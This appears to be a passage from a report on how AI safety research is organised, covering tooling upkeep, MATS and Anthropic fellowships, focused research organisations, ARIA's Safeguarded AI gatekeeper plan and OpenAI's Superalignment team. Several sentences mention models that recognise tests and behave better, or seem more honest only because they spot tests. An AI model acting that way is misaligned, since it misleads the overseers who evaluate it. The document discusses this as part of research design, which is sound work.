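Invented tool results may also look unrealistic to the tested model, and a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. More engineering could make the situations more convincing, but it would use up some of the time saved.

### Software for "is" and "was"

The software for Greenblatt's unpublished "is" and "was" study at Redwood never had a chance to be used widely enough to justify the work of writing it. His method added up the effects of larger and larger groups of words, and the number of groups grows very fast. A passage of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and about 75 million groups of five. For groups of five, the calculations were so large that the team had to write a lot of code to make them feasible.

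On the Redwood podcast, Shlegeris recalls that the team went "headlong" through these problems instead of giving up and doing something easier. The method also worked better on specially designed models than on the usual kind, so other researchers would have had less use for the software. Greenblatt regrets the time he spent on the software and could not take the research much further afterwards.

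Greenblatt only partly regrets the research. He and Shlegeris still see some value in it, and he says he got moderately far. The quickest experiments might not have revealed how complicated the models' rules were. However, he now doubts that the method suited the way models work. More engineers could have sped up the calculations without resolving that doubt. The researchers could have tested the method with less work by stopping at pairs or groups of three and asking whether those results made the model any easier to understand.

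### Who should build the tools

Research organizations can put their engineers in a central platform team, place them inside research groups, or expect researchers to build what they need. Maintainers' accounts and job advertisements suggest the drawbacks of each arrangement, though none measures the three side by side.

A central team can serve many projects, but it has to learn what researchers want. To find out, Meyer spoke to about a dozen users in his first weeks. Lin writes that Neuronpedia's collaborations did not scale well, because they depended on a few engineers and took time to discuss and check with each researcher. In early 2025 he paused most major new features for two months to prepare the code for release, so that researchers could add the technical parts themselves. He still expected his side to do most of the work at first.

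Engineers inside a research group have less to explain and can notice sooner when a tool produces odd results. AISI's cyber team has its own infrastructure engineers, and Anthropic's interpretability team hires engineers directly. The interpretability company Goodfire built its own system to apply its methods to Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, in one overnight run. Its engineers made only small changes to an existing program for running models. The drawback is that several groups may each build nearly the same tool.

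Researchers who build their own tools can change them as soon as their research question changes. Ameisen told Latent Space that people who are good at testing their ideas quickly can move to a completely different area at Anthropic and do equally well there. But Greenblatt's case suggests a skilled researcher can build too much, particularly when no one else is waiting for the tool who might ask whether it is worth finishing.

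The best arrangement probably changes as a method matures. Nanda built TransformerLens as a researcher, and professional software engineers took it over once many people relied on it. The public circuit-tracing tool developed in a similar way. Anthropic credits its library to two Anthropic research fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Decode Research, the non-profit behind Neuronpedia, built the web interface. A later version can load models through NNsight, so it is no longer limited to the few its developers had selected. The fellows needed to understand the research, but other engineers could handle the interface and model loading because these were more general problems.

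### Who pays for upkeep

A research grant usually ends with a paper, but people may go on using the software for years. In April 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk, gave Meyer $90,000 to maintain TransformerLens and make large changes to it for a year, according to Longterm Wiki's *Year-long stipend to work as the primary maintainer of TransformerLens*. The grant comes to $180 for each of 500 repositories. If a researcher's time costs $60 an hour, the grant pays for itself when the library saves three hours of work per repository. If only 50 of the repositories are active research projects, the library has to save 30 hours on each, which is plausible when a project uses it throughout.

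Even so, Meyer sought bridge funding on Manifund in 2025. He asked for $10,000 for two months' work on the new adapters and $3,000 for a junior contributor. Anything more, up to a total of $30,000, would go towards supporting the library. It may be easier to raise money for a new feature than for answering questions and fixing bugs. Nanda, who had suggested that Meyer apply, funded the two months himself. He disclosed that he had created the library and that several of his projects would benefit. His support helped keep the library going, but few tools have a creator who can also pay for maintenance.

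NDIF's team published a conference paper on its software and asks users to cite it, which gives the engineers a publication to their credit and gives funders a citation count to consider. Neuronpedia has several funders, including Anthropic, so losing one may affect it less.

Large public grants also run out. The Transmitter's *Open-source tools* reports that Neurodata Without Borders, a system for sharing recordings of brain activity, risked going unmaintained when its main grant ended in March 2026. The team behind FlyBase, a database of fruit fly genetics, has asked laboratories for donations after losing funding.

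A funder could instead have the projects that depend on a tool pay for its upkeep. If 20 projects each set aside 3% of a $100,000 annual grant, they would raise $60,000 a year, the rate Meyer asked for in 2025. The funder would probably have to make this a condition of the grants, because each project could otherwise use the free software and leave the others to pay.

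## Programmes in which one mentor supervises many small projects

With free tools such as TransformerLens and Inspect, two newcomers can run a small safety experiment without an engineering team, but they still need someone to judge whether it is worth running. Fellowship programmes find them a mentor, a senior researcher who usually keeps a full-time job and gives each project an hour or two a week. MATS is one of the largest of these programmes, and it also ran the interviews with employers about the shortage of supervisors. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, the mentors are Anthropic researchers.

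### Mentors, fellows and hours

MATS's *Summer 2026* describes the programme's largest cohort so far. MATS then added an autumn cohort and now runs three a year, according to its job advertisement *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection*. Anthropic's fellows programme began as a six-month pilot and now lasts four months. Its next round starts in January 2027, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

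| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 to 12 weeks, with a possible extension of 6 to 12 months | 4 months, with a possible extension |
| Fellows | 120 in summer 2026, about 300 a year | 10 to 15 in the pilot, no later figure |
| Mentors | 100 in summer 2026 | 15 named as examples |
| Mentor's time | At least 1 hour a week with each fellow | Not stated |

MATS had only 1.2 fellows per mentor that summer. It expands supervision mainly by recruiting many senior researchers who can each spare a little time. If every fellow gets one hour a week, the 100 mentors provide 120 hours a week, as much as six leads who each supervise for 20 hours. MATS also pays the fellows ($6,400 a month in winter 2027), so a mentor may be able to take some on even when the mentor's employer has headcount rules that prevent hiring.

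The hours vary between streams, the groups in which fellows work with one or more mentors. The entry for Alex Turner comes from Turner's website.

| Stream | Mentor's regular time each week |
|---|---|
| Neel Nanda (interpretability) | 1.5 hours per pair of fellows |
| Arthur Conmy (interpretability) | 1 hour in a group, plus unscheduled meetings |
| Alex Turner | About 45 minutes per fellow, plus a team lunch |
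| Alignment Research Center (mathematical theory) | At least 1 hour per fellow, often 2 to 3 |
| Agent foundations (when people can justifiably trust AI) | 1 hour per fellow, plus a 2-hour group meeting |

The two theoretical streams offer the most time, perhaps because their fellows have fewer experiments to run between meetings, but five streams are too few to establish a pattern. A MATS staff member writes in *What I like about MATS and Research Management* that the default meeting is 30 minutes, so some fellows may get less than the advertised hour.

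One group of MATS mentors, the megastream, shares applicants and infrastructure. At the start of the programme, Anthropic holds a session in which dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere pitch projects. Fellows try some out for about a week, then state their preferences. The trial lets them discover that a project is impractical before they commit the rest of the summer to it. Whoever pitched a project becomes its primary mentor and decides its main milestones. Some teams meet daily without a mentor.

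### What research managers do

MATS also employs research managers, who meet most fellows and mentors every week. In *About my Job*, one of them describes the work in London in 2025. The manager and fellow meet for about 30 minutes a week to discuss progress, well-being, planned experiments and goals for the next week. They also prepare for the fellow's meeting with the mentor, for instance by working out which uncertainties to raise. The manager then spends about another hour per fellow on follow-up, which includes commenting on drafts, tidying notes for the mentor and sorting out logistics. At about an hour and a half per fellow, the manager may spend more time on a project than its mentor does.

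MATS's advertisements do not give the total number of research managers. According to MATS's *Senior Research Manager*, a senior manager starts with a team of three or four, and each team supports roughly 20 to 64 fellows. That could mean 7 fellows per manager (20 divided by three) to 16 (64 divided by four). At an hour and a half per fellow, this would take each manager 10 to 24 hours a week. A cohort of 120 would need between 8 and 18 managers.

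The London manager had spent ten years as a technical product manager in finance. The manager did not always need deep technical knowledge, because asking about priorities and doubts could help even when the fellow only outlined the project. But the manager advises anyone considering the job to check that they understand the research field broadly and want to keep up with it.

The manager also warns that too much support and too little criticism early on can lead a fellow to run uninformative experiments. MATS's milestones might add to the problem. *Applying to MATS* lists a research plan and a final poster presentation, and a manager who helps a fellow finish both on time may be slow to suggest abandoning the project. The mentor could suggest it, but may know the project mainly from a short weekly meeting and the manager's notes.

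### Neel Nanda's arrangement

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, he explains how he selected and supervised them in the round that began in 2025:

1. Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They send him a write-up of what they learned, with up to two more hours for a summary. They may use language models throughout.
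2. About 32 people join a paid online phase of five weeks. For the first three they read, attend talks and try projects lasting a few days. For the last two they work full-time in pairs on a research sprint.
3. About eight people, chosen largely on their sprint projects, continue for 12 weeks in person. Each pair writes a paper and meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week.
4. Many stay on for another 3 to 12 months to finish the paper or write a second.

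For summer 2026 he again planned a five-week phase for about 32 people, as *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) announced.

Meeting with four pairs takes 6 hours a week, or 45 minutes per person. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he could fit eight fellows into one evening, but he had about 16 because he is not very good at getting people to move on. At 45 minutes each, they would take about 12 hours a week.

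Nanda's fellows seem to have managed better than the participants at REMIX, although 45 minutes is not much more than the half hour that a single lead could have given each of REMIX's 40 participants. His selection process may explain the difference. He had already seen each fellow work alone for at least 12 hours and in a pair for two weeks, and had turned down most of the other candidates. Prior experience doesn't explain it, since five of the eight fellows in one cohort had done little interpretability before.

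He also limits what he helps with. Most of a project is writing code and running experiments, and a fellow usually finds out within hours whether the code works. Finding out whether the project was a good idea can take months, so people develop that judgment slowly, but someone who has it can give an opinion in minutes. Suppose two fellows find a direction in a model's activations that is strong whenever the model lies. A mentor might ask whether it is also strong when the model writes fiction. If it is, the fellows may have found a sign of invented content rather than deception, and they have saved weeks of work by checking.

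This division leaves the code largely unchecked. Nanda often doesn't read it and says "I just hope it's not full of bugs." He may notice an implausible result, but a believable but wrong number caused by a bug could end up in the paper. Some research managers at MATS can review code, which would partly fill this gap.

Nanda has no fixed rule for stopping a 12-week project, but he helps fellows recognize dead ends. He advises people who are still exploring a problem to ask every day or two whether they have learned anything, to change tools if they haven't, and to step back from any narrow hypothesis within about a week. The sprint is a firmer limit, because most pairs do not continue to the next phase. But in one round, he helped 8 to 10 people who had not advanced write papers based on their sprints.

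The arrangement does not suit everyone. Nanda warns that the competition can be very stressful and that more than 30 people share one mentor during the online phase. To help them learn without him, he has collected papers, tutorials and source code in a 600,000-token file that they can load into a language model and ask questions about. The file cannot replace the shared context that fellows would get by working next to their team.

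### Separating people management from research direction

Companies can divide a lead's job similarly, with one person responsible for careers and delivery and another for research direction. DeepMind reportedly separates people managers from research leads, and several growing technical organizations have done the same. Shan Carter and Chris Olah divided the job this way on Anthropic's interpretability team.

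A research lead in this arrangement needs good judgment about experiments and enough time to look at results, while a people manager needs to notice when someone is stuck, settle conflicts and keep work moving. Some employers told MATS in 2024 that research vision and a willingness to compromise are rarely found in the same person, so they looked for managers with people skills and relied on existing leaders for the vision.

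The split makes hiring easier only if the manager doesn't need to be as strong a researcher. In April 2024, Anthropic's interpretability team considered manager its most important role to fill. It had trouble finding candidates because it wanted management experience, a background in research or engineering, and enthusiasm for its research agenda.

Having a separate manager and research lead can also leave engineers with conflicting instructions. Suppose the manager has promised a result by the end of the quarter, and in the sixth week the lead decides the question was wrong. An engineer who follows the lead will have nothing to deliver. If the manager decides on promotions without understanding why the lead dropped the project, the engineer has a reason to finish it anyway. The lead therefore has to spend some time explaining research decisions to the manager and helping assess the engineers'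 work.

DeepMind's separation of managing people from guiding research may not apply to every team. Nanda says he both manages his team of about eight and guides its research. But he thinks management is a very different skill from research, and that famous researchers often make the worst supervisors because they are too busy or have little interest in developing people.

### Outcomes and selection

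MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and it reports more than 215 publications over four years. Anthropic says that over 80% of fellows in earlier cohorts produced papers and over 40% received full-time offers. Seven of Nanda's former fellows were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies in 2025, and two led teams at the UK AI Security Institute.

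Selection explains part of this. Applicants for MATS's empirical track may have to pass a coding test of three to five hours, and mentors then rank the people they want. Arthur Conmy and Joshua Engels, two of Nanda's best-known fellows, had already written several good interpretability papers. If 60% of the people MATS accepted would have entered the field anyway, the programme would have added 15 percentage points rather than 75. Nobody knows the real share. Anthropic chooses both its fellows and its employees, so the 40% mainly shows that the fellowship works as a long assessment of job candidates.

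Surveys have a similar weakness. *Where do MATS alumni go?* analyses answers from 123 alumni in 2025 and warns that successful people were more likely to reply. In the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, participants rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at 9.2 out of 10 on average, and mentors rated theirs at 8.2. Participants rated the mentorship itself at 8.1. They evidently liked the programme, but their ratings don't measure how much their research improved.

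A better test would compare applicants who barely got in with those who barely missed out, since the two groups should be nearly equal in ability. MATS began reviewing applications centrally in summer 2026, which should make this comparison easier than it was when each stream used its own standards.

### Many small projects or one large one

Critics of this model can point to Anthropic's own advertisement for the fellowship, in which the company says that the most important AI research "will be big science" and that it prefers a few large efforts to smaller puzzles. Yet it offers fellows four-month projects, mostly on open models and public interfaces. In that time, a fellow could not have built the system for shuffling 100 terabytes of activations or trained the largest cross-layer transcoders.

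Fellows also have a reason to keep their projects separate. Nanda calls a paper a portable credential, because employers value it wherever the author wrote it. A fellow looking for a job may gain more from a small paper of their own than from spending three months improving another team's evaluation.

Citations to MATS's research are unevenly distributed. MATS reports over 17,000 citations and an h-index of 59, meaning that 59 publications have at least 59 citations each. If it has 215 publications in all, the other 156 have at most 59 citations each, or about 9,200 together. The top 59 must then have at least 7,800, or 46% of the total. Many papers with few readers would fit the critics' view, but would also fit a programme that tries many ideas and finds a few good ones. Citations are weak evidence of whether a paper made any AI system safer.

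The argument for small projects is that each idea takes little work to test. Nanda's sprint has about 16 pairs working for two weeks, or 64 person-weeks. If one idea in ten is good, the chance that at least one of the 16 is good is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. Eight people could spend the same 64 person-weeks on a single idea for eight weeks, with a 10% chance that it is good. However, two weeks may not be enough to tell whether an idea is good. If one in five poor ideas also looks promising, there will be about three of them alongside one or two good ones, and the mentor has to tell them apart.

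Small projects can also train future leads, because fellows make more of the decisions than they would as junior members of a large team. Conmy went on to lead applied interpretability at DeepMind and now mentors MATS fellows. He also interviews people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda has no room for. MATS says that Joseph Bloom, another of Nanda's former fellows, heads model transparency at the AI Security Institute. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says in a MATS announcement that Apollo almost certainly would not exist without the programme. These are success stories, and Conmy was already an accomplished researcher, but even a few new leads a year could matter when supervisors are scarce.

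Testing ideas is useful only if someone develops the good ones further. Nanda thinks researchers outside the companies should aim to convince a company's safety team that an idea is worth the team's time. But Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours podcast host Wiblin in December 2025 that his team already knew many useful things to do and had a greater need for people who would build the obvious solution into Gemini without damaging something else. Such work needs software engineers who know the company's systems, and a 12-week project on open models gives fellows little practice at it.

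## Focused research organizations, scientific consortia and OpenAI's Superalignment team

Some scientific tools take 20 engineers five years to build, far more labor than a mentor with two fellows can provide. In other sciences, funders have set up separate organizations for such projects, and several proposals would do the same for AI safety. How well this works depends largely on how much the leads know about the method when they start hiring.

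### What a focused research organization is

A focused research organization (FRO) is a time-limited non-profit whose full-time staff build one defined scientific tool or dataset. Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues argued for the format in a 2022 Nature article, *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*. They suggested a budget of about $20 million to $100 million for around five years, and milestones fixed in advance, such as a tenfold improvement in an instrument's resolution.

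Focused research organizations are meant for work that neither universities nor companies have much reason to do. According to the Federation of American Scientists, academic careers reward publishable results more than large team efforts, and a company cannot easily profit from something anyone can use for free.

Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to set up FROs, and it had launched almost a dozen by 2025. Their *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* describes the usual FRO as having 10 to 30 full-time employees, a budget of $20 million to $50 million, and a lifespan of three to seven years. Over five years, that comes to roughly $330,000 to $400,000 per employee per year, including equipment. One FRO, E11 Bio, is trying to make mapping the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper.

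Convergent first modelled its milestones on those of DARPA, the US defence research agency, which writes numerical targets into its contracts. This worked badly because nobody could predict the right targets years ahead. FROs now keep a fixed long-term aim but revise their near-term goals several times a year. They also set go/no-go points, when a team checks whether the project still makes sense and may abandon it. Founders often struggled to manage a fast-growing staff, so Convergent recommends hiring operational and technical leads from industry early.

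Marblestone and Gamick estimate that science has perhaps 100 to 200 gaps that suit an FRO. Filling them all would cost between $2 billion and $10 billion at the usual FRO budgets. Marblestone and Gamick think most research should stay in existing institutions.

### The Lean FRO

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, and Sebastian Ullrich founded the Lean FRO in the summer of 2023 to make Lean faster and easier to use.

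| | Lean FRO's first year |
|---|---|
| People hired | 11 |
| Code changes merged | 1,545, or about 30 a week |
| Reported problems closed | 406 |
| Monthly active users | Up 49% |
| Packages | Up 372% |
| Courses using Lean | Up 89% |

Lean FRO's *Year 1 in Review*, the source of these figures, also lists shortfalls. The reference manual was unfinished, the team had been slow to help new users, and some of its improvements had caused technical problems. Two of the team's five measures of success had not worked well. The time needed to check a million lines of Lean was hard to interpret, and the team could not reliably calculate how much extra work a formal proof takes.

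The review names four donors but gives no total budget. A Lean FRO presentation from 2025 shows a team of about 20, including the founders. At the cost per employee implied by Convergent's ranges, a team of that size would cost $7 million to $8 million a year, though a software project may cost less because it needs no laboratory. Alex Gerko, the founder of a trading firm, provided new funding in July 2025. The FRO wants to eventually become a foundation like those that support Rust and Linux, because Lean will still need maintenance after the fixed term ends.

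With two founders and about 18 other staff, the FRO would have about nine people per founder, well above the five or six per group that FAR.AI planned for, though the founders probably don't supervise everyone directly. A large ratio is more plausible here than in most research because Lean already worked when the FRO started and an engineer can test a change by rechecking existing proofs.

### How the Human Genome Project divided its work

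The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, set out to read the roughly 3 billion bases, or letters, of human DNA. By 2001, 20 centres in six countries were contributing. In outline, they worked as follows:

1. Laboratories cut the DNA into overlapping pieces of about 150,000 bases and mapped where on the chromosomes each piece belonged.
2. Each centre took responsibility for particular chromosomes or regions. Japanese and German groups, for example, shared chromosome 21.
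3. The centre broke each piece into fragments short enough for its machines to read, and a program reassembled the piece from the overlaps.
4. Specialists closed the remaining gaps and resolved unclear stretches.

The map let the centres divide the work. Covering the genome takes at least 20,000 pieces of that size, and each centre could finish its own pieces without waiting for the others. If two centres with adjacent regions disagreed about the order of the bases where those regions met, they could compare the overlapping pieces.

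The centres also shared a quality standard of no more than one error in 10,000 bases. If an auditor resequenced ten finished pieces containing 1.5 million bases in total, they should find at most 150 errors. A centre on another continent can apply this acceptance test without judging what the genes do, and centres did check samples of each other's work.

In 1996, the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed to publish assembled DNA sequences longer than about 1,000 bases, if possible within 24 hours. Other scientists could then search for genes immediately, and anyone could see which regions were progressing. The rule probably had to apply to every centre, because each gave up the chance to study its data before competitors saw it.

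The Human Genome Project declared success in 2003 with about 8% of the genome still missing. Most of the missing DNA was highly repetitive, and short fragments of repetitive DNA are too similar for software to place correctly. More centres using the same method would not have solved this. Another consortium completed the sequence in 2022 using machines that could read much longer fragments.

### How LIGO checks a discovery

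The LIGO Scientific Collaboration uses two detectors in the United States to search for gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space. Its analysts work in groups by type of signal, such as those from merging black holes, short bursts of unknown shape, or the steady signal of a spinning neutron star. All the groups use the same calibrated data, so each can improve its own search without rebuilding the detector's software.

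Before LIGO publishes a result, members who did not do the analysis review the code and the findings, and the rest of the collaboration can comment. The 2016 paper on the first detection lists about 1,000 authors in alphabetical order. Members qualify as authors by spending enough time on the collaboration's work, which can include calibration and software maintenance.

Shared authorship rewards work that would rarely earn anyone a separate paper. Fellows in short mentoring programmes have little reason to do this kind of work. But an outsider cannot tell from LIGO's author list who had the important idea, so an employer has to ask.

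LIGO has also tested its whole procedure with a false signal. In September 2010, a few people secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate a gravitational wave. The analysts found the signal, studied it for months and prepared a paper before they learned in March 2011 that it was artificial. A safety organization could similarly hide a known fault in a model and see whether its auditors find it.

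### What the leads had settled first

| | Known method | Measurable product | Stable interface between parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | Reading short DNA fragments | Sequence with at most one error in 10,000 bases | Mapped pieces of DNA |
| LIGO | Measuring changes in distance with lasers | Sensitivity of the detectors | Calibrated data in a common format |
| Lean FRO | A working proof checker | Faster checking, more users | The kernel's rules |

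LIGO used a known method, but its first detectors ran for years without finding a gravitational wave. Its engineers could still measure the smallest distortion they could detect, and so tell whether a change to the equipment had helped. A team trying to make an AI system honest has no equally good measure. If the system gives fewer false answers in a test, it may have become more honest or only better at recognizing tests.

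The three conditions apply to the part of a project that many people share. LIGO still needs people to invent new ways to search its data, and mathematicians using Lean still have to find the proof.

### The Great Refactor

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has proposed an FRO that would make widely used software harder to attack. It would use AI models to rewrite old code before criminals and hostile governments can use AI to find the flaws, but it would not study the models themselves.

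Much of that code is in C or C++, which let a program read or write memory it should not touch. Suppose a visitor sends a server the word "hello", claims it has 500 letters, and asks for it back. A careless C program may return "hello" plus 495 characters of whatever is next to it in memory, perhaps including a password. The programming language Rust prevents most such errors, many before the program runs. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) attributes about 70% of security vulnerabilities in C and C++ code to memory errors.

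The proposed budget is $100 million over five years to secure 100 million lines of code before 2030, or $1 a line. IFP expects about 70% of the money to go to expert staff. At $300,000 per person per year, that would pay for about 47 people. Each would have to secure around 430,000 lines a year, or almost 2,000 every working day. A reviewer who carefully reads 200 lines an hour would need nearly ten hours a day just to read them.

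So the project depends on automated checks. One is differential fuzzing, in which a program runs the old and new versions on huge numbers of varied inputs and looks for differences in behavior. Google's security team used AI to translate giflib, a C library for GIF images, into Rust and checked the result this way. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new version ran about as fast as the original, but that the work still needed human oversight.

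Translation may cost less than IFP assumed. The developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, used Claude to translate 535,000 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust. According to Root.cz's *JavaScriptový runtime Bun byl přepsán ze Zigu do Rustu za 11 dní*, this took 11 days and cost $165,000, or about 31 cents per original line. At that rate, 100 million lines would cost $31 million. But the developers kept the new code close to the old so that the two would be easy to compare. IFP also wants the new code to be better structured and pleasant to maintain, which makes it harder to compare with the old.

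IFP estimates that the project would save about $2 billion. It assumes that one vulnerability in 200 leads to an attack costing $4.8 million, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. The average cost per vulnerability is then $24,000 + $3,000 = $27,000. If 70% of vulnerabilities are memory errors, savings of $2 billion imply about 106,000 vulnerabilities, or roughly one per 1,000 lines. IFP doesn't state this figure. If the true rate were a tenth as high, the project would save $200 million, still twice its cost.

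The Great Refactor meets the three conditions better than most safety proposals. The method works on at least some programs, and engineers can count finished libraries and compare their behaviour with that of the originals. Each library already has an interface that other software relies on, so separate teams can work on separate libraries. Adoption is harder to control because the volunteers who maintain a library may not know Rust, and companies often run old software for years after a safer version comes out.

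IFP has not announced the $100 million. IFP reports in a later call for proposals that Herbie Bradley, who wrote the plan, has grants from IFP and other philanthropic funders to explore founding a non-profit. Its stated scope now includes critical infrastructure as well as open-source code.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original idea was to let an AI system act only after a separate "gatekeeper" had checked a mathematical proof that the action was safe enough.

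Suppose an AI system schedules the batteries on a power grid. Engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification, for example that the schedule must not raise the daily chance of a blackout by more than one in a million. The AI has to produce a schedule and a proof that the schedule meets the specification. A small program then checks the proof and accepts or rejects it. Checking a proof can be far easier than finding one, just as it is easier to confirm that 89 × 97 is 8,633 than to find those two factors.

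The proof is only as reliable as the model and the specification. If the engineers left a power line out of the model, the schedule could pass the check and still cause a blackout. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann acknowledges that people will need to audit these assumptions especially carefully.

ARIA divided the programme into tools, machine learning and applications. For the machine learning part, it planned to give a single grant of £18 million, almost a third of the whole budget, to a new organization. ARIA first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to develop full proposals. The winner would have worked from early 2026 to the end of 2027, with technical milestones and quarterly reports.

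ARIA never chose an applicant for the new organization. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said that AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities the organization was supposed to develop would soon appear anyway. He told two colleagues that he would probably select none of the applicants. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked why they didn't just stop the selection, an option Dalrymple had not considered. The chief executive agreed to stop it after a single call.

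| Part of the programme | Original plan | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for modelling and proof | Mainly for controlling physical systems | Wider scope, plus the £18 million |
| Machine learning | One new organization | Cancelled |
| Applications | A second round on physical systems such as energy grids | Second round dropped, main focus now cybersecurity |
| Programme director | David Dalrymple | Nora Ammann, with Dalrymple as technical adviser |

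Ammann's second reason for the changes is that governments have become less likely to agree in time to require gatekeepers. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invited teams to apply by 1 July 2026 either to build and verify security-critical components or to try to break them.

The cancelled organization resembled an FRO, with a fixed term, a grant and a technical target. It failed a basic test for FROs because companies now seemed likely to develop much of the product without it. ARIA learned this before spending the £18 million because it had paid for proposals first. If ARIA had given the whole grant to one team in 2024, changing course would have meant breaking up an organization.

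The remaining programme only partly meets the three conditions. Proof checkers work, and a DARPA programme showed a decade ago that formally verified software can be much harder to attack. But ARIA also wants a common mathematical language for systems as different as computer chips and supply chains. One group of researchers is developing this language while others build software to store and search what people write in it. The interface between the groups is therefore a research problem, whereas every centre in the genome project used the same definition of a base.

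### A "CERN for AI"

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, runs accelerators that no single country's physicists could easily afford. Collaborations of thousands of people build detectors around the accelerators and analyse the results. People now use "CERN for AI" to describe quite different plans, from a public laboratory for basic research to a shared computing centre.

The comparison is most convincing for computing. AI safety researchers outside the large companies often lack access to powerful models, and an international centre could run experiments for all of them, much as NDIF does for open models in the United States. The centre's engineers would have a known task and could measure their output in experiments run or computing hours provided.

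A CERN-style centre is weaker as a plan for solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Physicists at CERN disagree about theories but agree on how to record a collision and when a signal is strong enough to count as a discovery. Alignment researchers don't agree on an equivalent measurement, so a centre with 1,000 of them might run hundreds of unrelated projects that share computing hardware. This could still be worthwhile, but it would not give each lead a large team working towards one result.

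In February 2025, the European Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres, and compared the partnership behind them to CERN. The centres are mainly meant to let European companies and scientists train large models, so the plan is not a safety programme. Marblestone and Gamick prefer smaller organizations, partly because they consider projects on the scale of CERN "rare one-offs".

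### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI created its Superalignment team in July 2023 and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike co-led the team. They planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to have it work on the rest of the problem.

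The team had no known method. According to its launch statement, quoted in TweakTown's *OpenAI disbands team dedicated to mitigating existential risk of AI*, existing techniques would not work on superintelligent systems and the team needed "new scientific and technical breakthroughs". Its four-year timeline was therefore an ambition rather than an estimate based on earlier work.

It did find a way to measure progress on one part of the plan. People may one day have to supervise systems that know more than they do, so the team tested whether a weak model could supervise a strong one. In an experiment it published in December 2023, a weak model labelled examples, some of them wrongly, and the team trained a stronger model on those labels. It then calculated how much of the gap between the two models the training had closed:

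share recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong one gets 90% after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 labelled its examples. It recovered much less when judging which chatbot reply people would prefer. The fraction of the gap recovered could serve as an acceptance test. But the models in the experiment were not trying to deceive anyone, so a high score would not have shown that the method works on models that are.

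The team lasted about ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI dissolved the team and merged its work into the company's wider research.

### The promised compute

OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, to use over the next four years. In May 2024, about six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team never received this allocation. It got far less, and what it got came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Quartz, summarizing the same reporting, adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors.

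One of the sources said OpenAI had never made clear whether the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years or 5% a year. The difference is large, and the wording limited the pledge in another way too. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and doubled this every year. Because the pledge covered only what it had already secured, the team's share would shrink under either reading:

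| Year | OpenAI's total | Share if the team gets 20 units a year | Share if it gets 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

A smaller share might not have been a problem if the team had enough compute for its experiments. But people who remembered only "20% of compute" would have expected much more than OpenAI had promised.

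### Why the team ended

Leike blamed the company's priorities when he resigned, writing that his team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever did not make this complaint publicly and said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI. But he had voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023, and Goldman writes that he seemed to disappear after Altman returned. The team may therefore have lost much of its influence with senior management six months before it closed.

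OpenAI presented the end of the team as a reorganization that would spread safety work more widely through the company. John Schulman, a co-founder who took over the alignment work, left for Anthropic in August 2024. He said that lack of support was not his reason for leaving and that OpenAI's leaders were committed to alignment research. This partly contradicts Leike's account, but Schulman was describing a later period and may have had an easier relationship with the leadership.

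In August, Fortune (2024) named seven more researchers who had left, including Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who had worked on the weak-supervision experiment. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the number of staff working on the safety of very advanced AI, including those outside the Superalignment team, had fallen from about 30 to 16. With these departures, OpenAI also lost some of the team's shared context.

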